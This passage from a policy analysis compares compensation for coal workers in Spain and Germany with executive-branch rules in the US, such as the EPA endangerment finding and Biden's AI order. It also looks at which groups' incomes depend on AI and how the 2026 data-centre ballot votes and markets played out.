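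Campos and colleagues see the German settlement as an example of hold-up, in which a group that can block a change threatens to do so until it gets a better deal. In their account, the unions won both the €40 billion and the 2038 date this way. Four state governments added to the pressure because they wanted money for their regions. Two of them, Brandenburg and Saxony, had elections in September 2019 in which it seemed the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) might come first.

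Germany's regional fund alone comes to about €2 million for each lignite job, while Spain initially promised about €150,000 for each job it expected to end. The German figure overstates what workers gained, because the fund pays for projects that serve millions of people. One is a railway repair works in Cottbus, which opened in 2024 and is meant to employ about 1,200 people, including former power-station workers.

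### Whether the German settlement has held

Germany has changed the timetable in both directions since 2020. In October 2022 the government and RWE agreed to end lignite power in the Rhineland, the western coalfield, by 2030 instead of 2038. Eastern Germany kept the 2038 date. The government paid RWE no extra compensation but let it demolish the hamlet of Lützerath to reach the coal beneath it. The government also temporarily brought coal plants back from reserve after Russia cut gas supplies.

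The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in May 2025 kept 2038 as the final date, though it said the schedule for closing individual plants should depend on how fast companies build new gas-fired ones. The 2020 law also provides for regular reviews of the timetable, including in 2026, 2029 and 2032. Their main purpose was to see whether plants could close earlier, but opponents can also use each one to ask for a delay.

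The money has not won over voters in the eastern coalfields. In Görlitz, a Lusatian constituency with lignite mines and a large power station, the AfD's share of the vote rose from about 33 percent in the 2017 federal election, before the commission existed, to about 47 percent in 2025. The gap between its share there and its share in Saxony as a whole grew from about six points to about nine. In the Rhineland coalfield, where the exit will come eight years sooner, the AfD's share was much lower and closer to its share in the rest of western Germany.

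These figures do not show that compensation failed, because nobody knows how Görlitz would have voted without it. The region lost most of its industrial jobs after German reunification in 1990, and many of its young people left. Coal is only one of its voters' concerns, along with migration and distrust of the national parties. Still, the Spanish result comes from one election held soon after a promise, and voters' gratitude may not last for years. Several German parties also shared responsibility for the coal deal, so none could claim sole credit.

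### Drivers who lost money in Milan

Spain and Germany spread compensation across whole communities. A car ban in Milan lets researchers compare individuals, because people who lost money lived next door to people who did not. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor announced a weekday ban on older, dirtier cars in most of the city. The right-wing populist party Lega led the opposition. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,073 car owners in 2021 about their cars, their losses and their votes.

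The study focused on 293 owners of one banned type of car, diesels that met the Euro 4 European emissions standard. Their median loss was €3,750. Diesel owners may differ from petrol owners, for instance by driving more. To account for this, the researchers measured the voting gap between diesel and petrol owners among Euro 4 cars, then subtracted the same gap among newer Euro 5 cars, none of which the city had banned. They estimated that the ban made affected owners about 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega in the May 2019 European election. About 24 percent of the whole sample voted for the party.

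The affected drivers were as willing as other drivers to support cutting emissions, and more likely to say that governments and big firms should take responsibility for it. They seem to have objected to paying so much of the cost themselves. The study did not detect a loss of votes for the mayor's party among them. Lega gained mostly from people who had voted for small parties.

Milan also offered money to help people replace banned cars, with an average grant of €2,328 in the first year. Drivers who received a grant were no more likely to vote for Lega than drivers whose cars were still legal. This fits the idea that compensation prevents a backlash, but Colantone and colleagues warn that it may not be cause and effect. People had to apply, and those who did may have trusted the city more to begin with. Some recipients must also have voted before they got any money, or before they even qualified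 for it. Applications opened about seven weeks before the election, at first only to people on low incomes, and the survey recorded whether drivers had received a grant by January 2021.

### Why workers doubt promised help

Workers who accept a mine closure in return for compensation give up the mine first and get paid later. Before the closure, their union can strike, lobby or campaign against the government. Afterwards it has fewer members and no mine to defend, so a later government can cut the payments with little political risk. Workers who foresee this have good reason to refuse an offer that looks generous.

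A government can save money by making its promise of compensation more believable. Suppose a closure will cost a miner €100,000 in lost earnings, and the government promises €120,000 over several years. If the miner thinks there is a 70 percent chance of getting the money and a 30 percent chance of getting nothing, the promise is worth only €84,000. To make up for the lost earnings, the government could raise its offer to about €143,000 or persuade the miner that the chance of payment is at least 83 percent.

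Gazmararian and colleagues report that 71 percent of Americans surveyed by Alexander Gazmararian and Dustin Tingley were unsure that the government would keep its promises to invest in their communities. Local officials were even more doubtful. But a month after the Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022, most people thought that most politicians and companies were unlikely to try to reverse it. About half expected Republicans to try, though Republican voters were less likely to expect this of their own party. Three years later, Republicans in Congress did cut the law's subsidies.

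Spanish miners had their own reasons for doubt. In its 2018 decree, the government acknowledged that earlier coal plans had left the mining districts highly dependent on coal. La Moncloa (2023), the Spanish prime minister's office, reports that 104 local infrastructure projects from the 2013–2018 plan had not gone ahead on time. In May 2023 the government had to extend their deadline and budget.

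Several features made the 2018 deal more believable. Each miner had a legal right to a payment under a published formula, whereas a promise of "investment" gives nobody in particular a claim. People who had already retired early would keep their payments even if a later law changed the contributions needed for a pension. Unions and employers sat on the committee that checked whether the government was keeping its commitments, and the committee was still meeting in 2024. Union and company negotiators also said Ribera had been honest with them about wanting to close the mines sooner than they wanted.

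In the American surveys, people expected laws backed by both parties to last longer, and this made them more willing to support climate policy. Gazmararian and Tingley also found that being open about a project, for instance about how many of its jobs would go to local people, could reduce doubts. Germany's regional fund has further protection because several state governments expect money from it and would fight to keep it. But a promise that depends on a new budget every year is weaker than money already paid to workers.

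### American help for workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States made a similar bargain with workers over trade, and it went badly. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to people who lost their jobs because of imports. The programme helped President Kennedy win the unions' support for cutting tariffs. But workers had to prove that tariff cuts were the main cause of their losses, and the government approved no applications until 1969.

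Congress made it easier to qualify for US Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, then cut the benefits in 1981. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. But the programme reached only a small share of the people who lost jobs to imports, many of whom never applied. In July 2022 Congress let its authority to accept new groups of workers expire. Proposals to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI will have to win over people who remember programmes like this one.

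By then the unions had long stopped seeing the programme as a fair exchange. They supported Kennedy's trade bill in 1962, but by the early 1970s they were campaigning for limits on imports, and their leaders called the assistance "burial insurance".

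## Rules made by the executive: the EPA's greenhouse-gas finding and Biden's AI order

Spain and Germany gave their promises to coal workers the force of law. Many American rules have a weaker basis because a president or an agency made them under older laws, without a new vote in Congress, and a later president can undo them the same way. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order, then less than fifteen months old, within hours of taking office in January 2025. His administration took about thirteen months to announce, complete and bring into force the repeal of the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

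### What depended on the finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit an air pollutant from new vehicles if it contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants, so the agency had to decide whether they met this test. In December 2009 it concluded that six gases did, including carbon dioxide and methane, and that new vehicles contributed to the pollution. The finding set no limits itself, but it required the EPA to set them. Without it, the agency had no power under that part of the act to limit greenhouse gases from cars and trucks.

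Power stations come under another part of the act, which requires the EPA to make a judgement about each type of source. When the EPA wrote carbon rules for power stations in 2015, it relied on the 2009 finding for the science. Repealing that finding, which concerns vehicles, therefore weakens the case for the power-station rules but does not end them.

The finding stayed in place for sixteen years, but the limits changed with each president. Trump's first administration cut the required yearly improvement in new cars from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent, and Biden's then set limits that could have made more than half of new cars electric by 2032. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames Congress for never passing a comprehensive climate law. It argues that agency rules can be "repealed almost as easily as they are enacted", and that this discourages long-term investment.

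Trump's first administration left the finding in place. A federal appeals court had upheld it in 2012, and rebutting the scientific record would have been hard. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding, mostly without disputing the science. According to Nashashibi's *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards*, the agency decided that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles over global climate change. It cited the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance.

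The repeal removed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, along with the credits carmakers could save or trade, according to Morgan Lewis' *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding, Eliminates Federal Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2026). Fuel-economy standards remain, but the fine for missing them is now zero, so carmakers face almost no federal pressure to cut carbon emissions.

Supporters of repeal have a reasonable case. Cato argues that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act for local pollutants, which behave very differently from greenhouse gases, and that using it for climate policy has cost a great deal for little benefit. The EPA estimated that repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion, though this figure leaves out the harm from extra warming.

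### What the regulated industries wanted

The three industries with the most at stake wanted weaker rules, but much of what they asked for fell short of full repeal. The carmakers' main association said Biden's standards were too hard to meet, but did not endorse repealing the finding. Tesla asked the EPA to keep the finding. It earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling credits under emissions rules in several countries, so it had a financial reason to defend the rules, as did the makers of new coolants who defended the limits on HFCs.

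The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, supported repeal for vehicles, which burn much of what its members sell. But it wanted the EPA to keep its authority over stationary sources such as refineries and power stations, because that authority helps protect oil companies from lawsuits. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for billions of dollars over climate damage, and dozens of similar cases are under way. Chemnick (2026) explains in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* that the companies and the Justice Department argue that regulating climate pollution is up to the EPA, not state courts. That argument is weaker if the EPA says it lacks the authority to regulate. By August the White House had held up the repeal of Biden's power-station rules for more than three months, and Chemnick suggests that officials may have been waiting for the Supreme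 Court to hear the Boulder case on 5 October.

Utilities had a similar interest. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a climate lawsuit against five power companies because Congress had given the EPA authority over their emissions. When coal states challenged that authority in 2022, several large utilities sided with the EPA in court. Many utilities still objected to Biden's power-station standards, which would have required some plants to capture most of their carbon.

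The pressure for full repeal came largely from conservative lawyers, think tanks and officials, some of whom had petitioned against the finding for years. Some of these groups have taken fossil-fuel money, so their ideological motives are hard to separate from industry's interests. Companies created much of the demand for weaker rules, but the administration went further than many of them had asked, so industry pressure doesn't fully explain the reversal. Companies that preferred to keep some federal authority also did little to save it, which suggests that those willing to accept a rule won't necessarily confront a president over it.

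### The lawsuit over the repeal

States, cities and environmental groups began challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, the day the EPA published it. On 22 April the court put off setting a timetable for the main arguments (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*), and it still had not set one by mid-August.

In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. The agency had argued that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile because they would barely affect the climate. The challengers say that the EPA replaced the analysis behind this claim after the public had commented, using data and methods it had not disclosed. Menton, a lawyer who has long opposed the finding, suspects that the challengers want to delay a decision until 2029, when a Democrat might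 be president. Even if he is right about their motive, their complaint about the procedure could be valid.

The challengers have reason to fear a quick decision. If the Supreme Court rules that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases from vehicles, no later EPA could restore the finding unless Congress gave the agency the power again. Cato argues that the next administration could restore the finding as easily as this one dropped it, but that is true only if the courts leave the question open.

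### What Biden's AI order required

Biden's order of October 2023 also relied on an old law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry and penalise firms that refuse. Biden used it to require reports from any company training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological. No publicly known model had reached the higher threshold at the time.

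Biden's order mainly required developers to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. It did not let the government block a release. A federal standards agency wrote guidance on how to test.

Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that minimum capacity would take about twelve days at full speed to train a model at the reporting threshold for models, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

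The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never completed it. When Trump revoked the order, the reporting duty ended and nothing replaced it. Three days later he told agencies to find and undo other actions taken under the order. In April 2025 the White House replaced the guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI that the Biden administration had issued under the order, but kept a requirement to check the riskiest uses.

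NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, attacked the order as red tape. Critics also said that Biden was stretching a wartime production law, much as the EPA's opponents said the agency was stretching the Clean Air Act. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI start-ups, cited Biden's approach to AI as one reason they backed Trump. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

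The largest developers did not campaign publicly for revocation, and they had already promised Biden in 2023 to test their models voluntarily. But their enthusiasm for regulation faded. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but had reversed his position by May 2025, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025).

### The safety institute and the chip rule

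Biden's Commerce Department also created an AI Safety Institute to test models and develop standards. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it examine new models before release. That October, more than sixty companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law. Congress did not act, so the institute's future depended on the next administration.

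Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* described reports in February 2025 that the institute faced deep cuts. It survived, but the administration dropped "safety" from its name that June and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, though others think closer ties could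 bring the centre more money and influence. OpenAI has asked for more support for the centre, so pressure from the largest developers does not explain its decline.

Companies fought much harder against a rule on chip exports that the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office. The rule let close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, kept existing bans on sales to countries such as China, and capped sales to most others. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, denounced it, as did the cloud company Oracle and the semiconductor industry's trade association. Microsoft asked for looser limits on friendly countries. Anthropic wanted strict controls and stood to gain from them because it competes with Chinese developers.

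On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would repeal the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Opponents had a serious argument, since the rule capped sales to friendly countries such as Switzerland and Poland and might have pushed some buyers towards Chinese suppliers. But the view that industry drives reversals fits this case much better than it fits the repeal of the endangerment finding, because a few firms stood to lose a great deal in sales and lobbied openly against the rule.

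### What exists in late 2026

Trump returned to AI safety with an executive order in June 2026. It sets up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities, and asks developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not let the government approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

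Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes giving the assessment to independent research centres that do not depend on developers for money.

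On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

- controls on dangerous abilities during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

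The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply.

In October Trump also announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. None of these measures requires a frontier developer to test, report or delay anything. Export controls on chips are binding, but they mainly regulate chip sellers. A December 2025 order on AI targets state laws, not developers.

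### Undoing an order, an agency rule and a statute

| | Executive order | Agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The president | The agency, after White House review | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses |
| Reasons required | None | A published explanation that responds to the main objections | None |
| Typical time | A day | One to three years | Months or years, if it happens at all |
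| Main obstacle | Few | The courts | Usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate |

To repeal a rule, an agency normally drafts a proposal, sends it to the White House for review and publishes it for comment. It then answers the comments, sends the final version for another review, publishes it and waits at least a month for it to take effect. Opponents can sue over a mistake made at any stage.

These lawsuits can succeed. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court decided that the administration had not justified the change, and airbags eventually became compulsory. Even a delay can be challenged in court. In October 2026 judges questioned how the EPA had extended deadlines for cutting methane from oil and gas sites, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

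Agencies can avoid some of these steps by not enforcing a rule, as the Commerce Department did with chips. Congress can also strike down recent rules with a simple majority if the president agrees, which makes rules from a president's last months especially vulnerable.

Statutes are usually the hardest rules to undo, but those on taxes and spending are an exception. Congress repealed the clean-energy credits in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A duty to test AI models would be harder to repeal this way, because Senate rules let members object to parts of a budget bill that have little to do with the budget. The fines for violating that duty would be easier to repeal, since Congress used the 2025 budget bill to end carmakers' fuel-economy fines.

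### Whether rules should be easy to reverse

A rule that is easy to reverse can also be corrected quickly, which matters because AI changes so fast. Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was only a rough guide to danger when he chose it. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable without using more computing power in training, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models. If Congress had put that number into a statute, changing it might have taken years, but the order let the commerce secretary update it. Trump's shift in June 2026 also shows that an administration can respond to new risks without waiting for Congress.

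But a president can abolish such a rule as easily as correct it. Trump ended the reporting duty Biden had imposed rather than replacing its threshold with a better one, and about sixteen months passed before he asked developers for anything similar, on a voluntary basis. Companies also have less reason to build testing teams for a rule that may disappear at the next election, so they have less to lose if it does.

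Lawmakers can make a rule's details easy to change without making the whole rule easy to repeal, as governments did with the Montreal Protocol. An AI statute could require developers to test their models and let an agency decide which models to cover and which tests to require. A hostile administration could still set the threshold for coverage so high that no model met it, but it would have to explain why, and opponents could challenge the explanation in court.

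## Who earns a living from AI, and which safety rules would cost them

Biden's reporting duty affected only a few companies. Stricter AI rules could affect many more people, because programmers, electricians, pension savers and town councils all now get income from AI. Most of them would lose nothing if a law made developers publish their safety plans, but many could lose a lot if a law paused training. The table shows roughly what each group would lose under the four kinds of rule.

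| Group | Disclosure | Testing and audit | Duties on deployers | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and staff | Little | Fees, and much more if launches slip | Some lost sales | Much of the company's value |
| Chip and cloud firms | Almost nothing | Little | Some lost sales | Orders for new data centres |
| Shareholders and pension funds | Almost nothing | Little | Little | Large losses, spread over millions of people |
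| Construction trades | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Jobs |
| Towns with data centres | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Future tax revenue |
| States that tax technology incomes | Almost nothing | Little | Little | Income tax |
| Businesses that use AI | Nothing | Later access to new models | Staff time and legal risk | Better tools they had hoped to buy |

### Developers and their staff

Few companies train frontier models, and each is large enough to lobby alone, so they have little trouble organising, but they disagree about what to ask for. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight in 2026, and President Trump resisted, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

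Many of their employees are paid partly in shares, so a rule that lowered a company's value would directly cost them money. Anthropic's staff gained a public market for their shares on 19 November 2026, when the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. A 1 percent fall would cost its shareholders about $17.5 billion.

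Even so, some AI researchers want much stricter rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Scholz said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." A few endorsements are weak evidence of what thousands of their colleagues think, but coal company employees rarely campaigned to close their own mines. AI researchers can also find other well-paid work more easily than miners could.

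### What a three-month delay might cost

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a testing rule makes a developer of that size wait three months to launch a new flagship model that is ready. Assume that with an on-time launch, its revenue would grow 20 percent a quarter for the next year, reaching $20.4 billion in the first of those quarters. The cost of waiting depends mostly on what the developer's rivals and customers do.

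| What happens during the delay | First-quarter revenue | Revenue lost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals have to wait too. Growth slips to 15 percent, then revenue recovers fully | $19.55 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Rivals launch on time. Growth slips to 5 percent, then revenue recovers fully | $17.85 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Rivals launch on time. Growth slips to 5 percent, then resumes at 20 percent from the lower level | $17.85 billion | $13.7 billion |

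The developer would lose less profit than revenue if it could use the idle computers for other work, such as research. On these assumptions, a delay that applies to everyone costs a company a third as much as one that applies to it alone, even if all its customers come back. DuPont preferred a treaty on CFCs to an American law for a similar reason.

Disclosure would cost a developer far less than a delay. If it takes the full-time work of twenty people who cost $500,000 each, the developer pays $10 million a year. The smallest loss in the table is 85 times that. By Olson's reasoning, a campaign that raised the chance of repeal by ten percentage points would be worth $1 million a year to a developer facing the disclosure rule, and at least $85 million to one facing the delay. That $85 million is more than the $79 million that rival groups of AI donors spent on congressional races in the 2026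 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

### Chip makers, cloud firms and their shareholders

Nvidia earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres. A disclosure law would hardly affect it, but a cap on computing power would cut its orders. It has fought limits on its sales before, when Biden restricted chip exports.

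Cloud companies have more mixed interests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already own a great deal of computing capacity, so they could charge more for it if governments made new data centres hard to build. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computers, so a long delay could ruin them. OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank have formed a lobbying group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its first task, according to Cawley (2026) in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, is to stop states from blocking data centres.

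Shareholders are much more numerous and much harder to organise. By late 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies that many pension funds follow. A saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index had more than $30,000 in those seven, often without having chosen any of them. Such savers have a financial stake in AI profits, but almost none would write to Congress about a testing law.

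Large funds can act for the people whose money they invest, and some have asked AI companies for more openness. In 2024 an investment fund linked to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI. The proposal won about 37 percent of the votes, including those of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Investors who own shares across the whole market may reasonably want to know about AI risks that could hurt their other holdings.

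### Construction workers

Unionised construction workers are probably the best-organised group of workers who earn money from AI. Union officials told Fortune (2026) that data centres provided at least 40 percent of their members' working hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of members' hours at a local electricians' union in the Washington area. North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents 14 crafts, gained a net 47,198 members in 2025, after growing by almost 100,000 over the previous two years. Its president, McGarvey, attributed the growth to training and to federal infrastructure and energy policies, so data centres do not explain all of it.

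Contractors have also done well. The head of a construction hiring platform told Fortune (2025) that some of the country's 50 largest contractors had doubled their revenue in a year through data-centre work. Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage* cites a trade association's estimate that each $1 billion of construction supports about 3,450 jobs. At that rate, the $86 billion of data-centre spending predicted for 2026 would support about 297,000 jobs, and there would be about 89,000 fewer if new limits cut that spending by 30 percent. These figures are rough because data centres may not need as many workers per dollar as other buildings.

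A finished data centre may employ only a hundred or so people, so builders depend on new projects. A halt on permits can therefore reduce their work even if every existing data centre stays open. In July 2026, New York's governor stopped new permits for very large data centres until the state had written rules for them. It was the first statewide halt, and contractors protested (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*).

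Two months later, AI companies and unions formed a joint group to work with governments on data-centre standards (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). The alliance gives developers a partner that many Democrats are reluctant to offend. But electricians can also wire hospitals and factories, so they depend less on data centres than miners did on coal. A government that paused AI construction could keep many of them in work by paying for power lines or housing instead.

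### Towns and state budgets

Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has recently received more than a third of its general revenue from them. Much of this comes from a tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value each year, so the county needs companies to keep replacing it. Yet in 2025 Loudoun stopped approving new data centres automatically and began to require public hearings. A place that already has the revenue may gain less from another one, and its residents have lived with the noise and the power lines.

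Other governments give up revenue to attract data centres. Texas exempts them from its sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The true cost is lower if some of the companies would have built elsewhere without it. Texas's newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants the state to end the exemption.

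California depends on technology workers more than on the buildings. Income tax is the state's largest source of revenue, and the top 1 percent of earners pay roughly 40 percent or more of it. An employee who already pays the top rate of 13.3 percent and receives $10 million in shares owes the state about $1.3 million on them. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, linked strong tax receipts to enthusiasm for AI and warned that share prices might be too high.

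Because California depends on technology incomes, a pause on AI development could force it to cut spending on schools and health care. Teachers and hospital workers have large unions, but they would probably fight the cuts more than the pause that caused them. So far, this dependence has not stopped the state from regulating. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

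### Businesses that use AI

If a safety rule delays a new AI model by three months, a bank or retailer can usually keep using its current one. Rules on companies that use AI affect it more directly. Suppose an employer with 5,000 staff spends $100,000 a year checking its hiring software for bias. That is $20 per employee, which is hardly enough to justify one company campaigning against the rule.

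The US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for many businesses that use AI, has pressed Congress to override state AI laws. But these businesses do not always have the same interests as AI developers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system benefits if the seller has to test it and disclose its faults, especially if patients might sue the hospital over a mistake. Businesses that oppose rules for themselves could therefore support rules for their suppliers.

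### Unions and artists who want stricter rules

Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a split in the AFL-CIO, which includes the building trades, between workers who see data centres as a source of jobs and others who expect AI to replace them. A union leader who demanded a halt to data centre construction would set one group of members against the other.

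After the November elections, the organiser Stephen Lerner called on unions to join the opponents of data centres, in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) points to a possible bargain. AI companies need builders and face growing public opposition, so construction unions could demand safety measures and job protection in return for their support. This would give construction workers a reason to defend some safety rules.

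Actors and writers have won limits on AI through strikes. In 2023 Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI, and actors won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them when creating digital copies of them. Their main concerns are pay and control over their own work, but they sometimes support broader rules. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but he vetoed it.

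Unions tend to want rules that address their own members' risks. Office workers gain most from duties on employers that use AI to hire, monitor or dismiss people. Those duties cost builders nothing, so the whole federation can support them more easily than a limit on development.

### How voters turned against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. In Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

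These places are not representative of the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But in an exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In the same poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote for Congress, though the question combined the two, so their effects can't be separated.

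*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents were mainly angry about utility bills and pollution. People who live beside a data centre are much easier to organise than the whole public that AI safety rules would protect. They could be useful allies for anyone who wants to limit AI development, but perhaps only for a while, because a company might win them over by paying for its own power supply without making its models any safer.

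*AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them. Their support for data centres may have had little to do with this, because Republicans supported them more than Democrats did, and Republicans lost across the country for many reasons.

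The largest effect on construction could come from Texas, where Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. She promised to halt new data centres until the state passes laws on issues including their use of water and power. Abbott had also ordered a stop to permits in September. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

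### Whether investors priced in regulation

On 5 November, two days after the elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. The largest companies on the exchange lost about $2.5 trillion in value. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) treats the fall as a market response to the new politics of AI.

The losses suggest that investors feared slower construction more than safety rules. According to the Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), Nvidia fell 9 percent and its rival AMD 17 percent, while three data-centre operators each lost more than 14 percent. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.4 percent. Alphabet, which owns Google and trains frontier models, lost only 2.2 percent, although a law on testing models should hurt it more than GE Vernova. Analysts at the bank UBS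 also focused on construction, and estimated that pauses threatened about 30 percent of the capacity due to open in 2028.

Investors knew most of the results by Wednesday, but the Nasdaq rose 1.4 percent that day. KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market* reports that chip shares were already falling, but that Amazon, Meta and Google surged because investors hoped new restrictions would make those companies spend less on data centres. On Thursday investors changed their minds, and the Nasdaq ended the two days down about 4 percent.

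Thursday's fall also had other causes. The index had peaked on 6 October, and investors were already worried about high interest rates and whether AI spending would pay off. CoreWeave's lenders were especially nervous, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record 12.7 percent a year, or about $1.27 million for every $10 million of debt. Interest rates do not explain the fall very well, however, because the yield on ten-year government bonds went down that day.

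Share prices also can't show how much regulation investors expected. Suppose investors thought that limits on construction would cut a chip maker's value by 30 percent, and the election raised their estimate of the odds of limits from 20 to 50 percent. The shares would fall by about 10 percent. They would fall by almost the same amount if investors thought the limits would cut the company's value by 60 percent and the election raised their estimate of the odds only from 20 to 35 percent.

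By 11 November the market was nearly back to its level before the fall, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*. After more turbulence, the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies, ended November down 4.6 percent but still up more than 7 percent for the year, according to trend.at's *Wall Street* (2026). On 1 December Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, reassured investors at a hearing in Congress, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,800, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026). That was about 2 percent below its level on election day.

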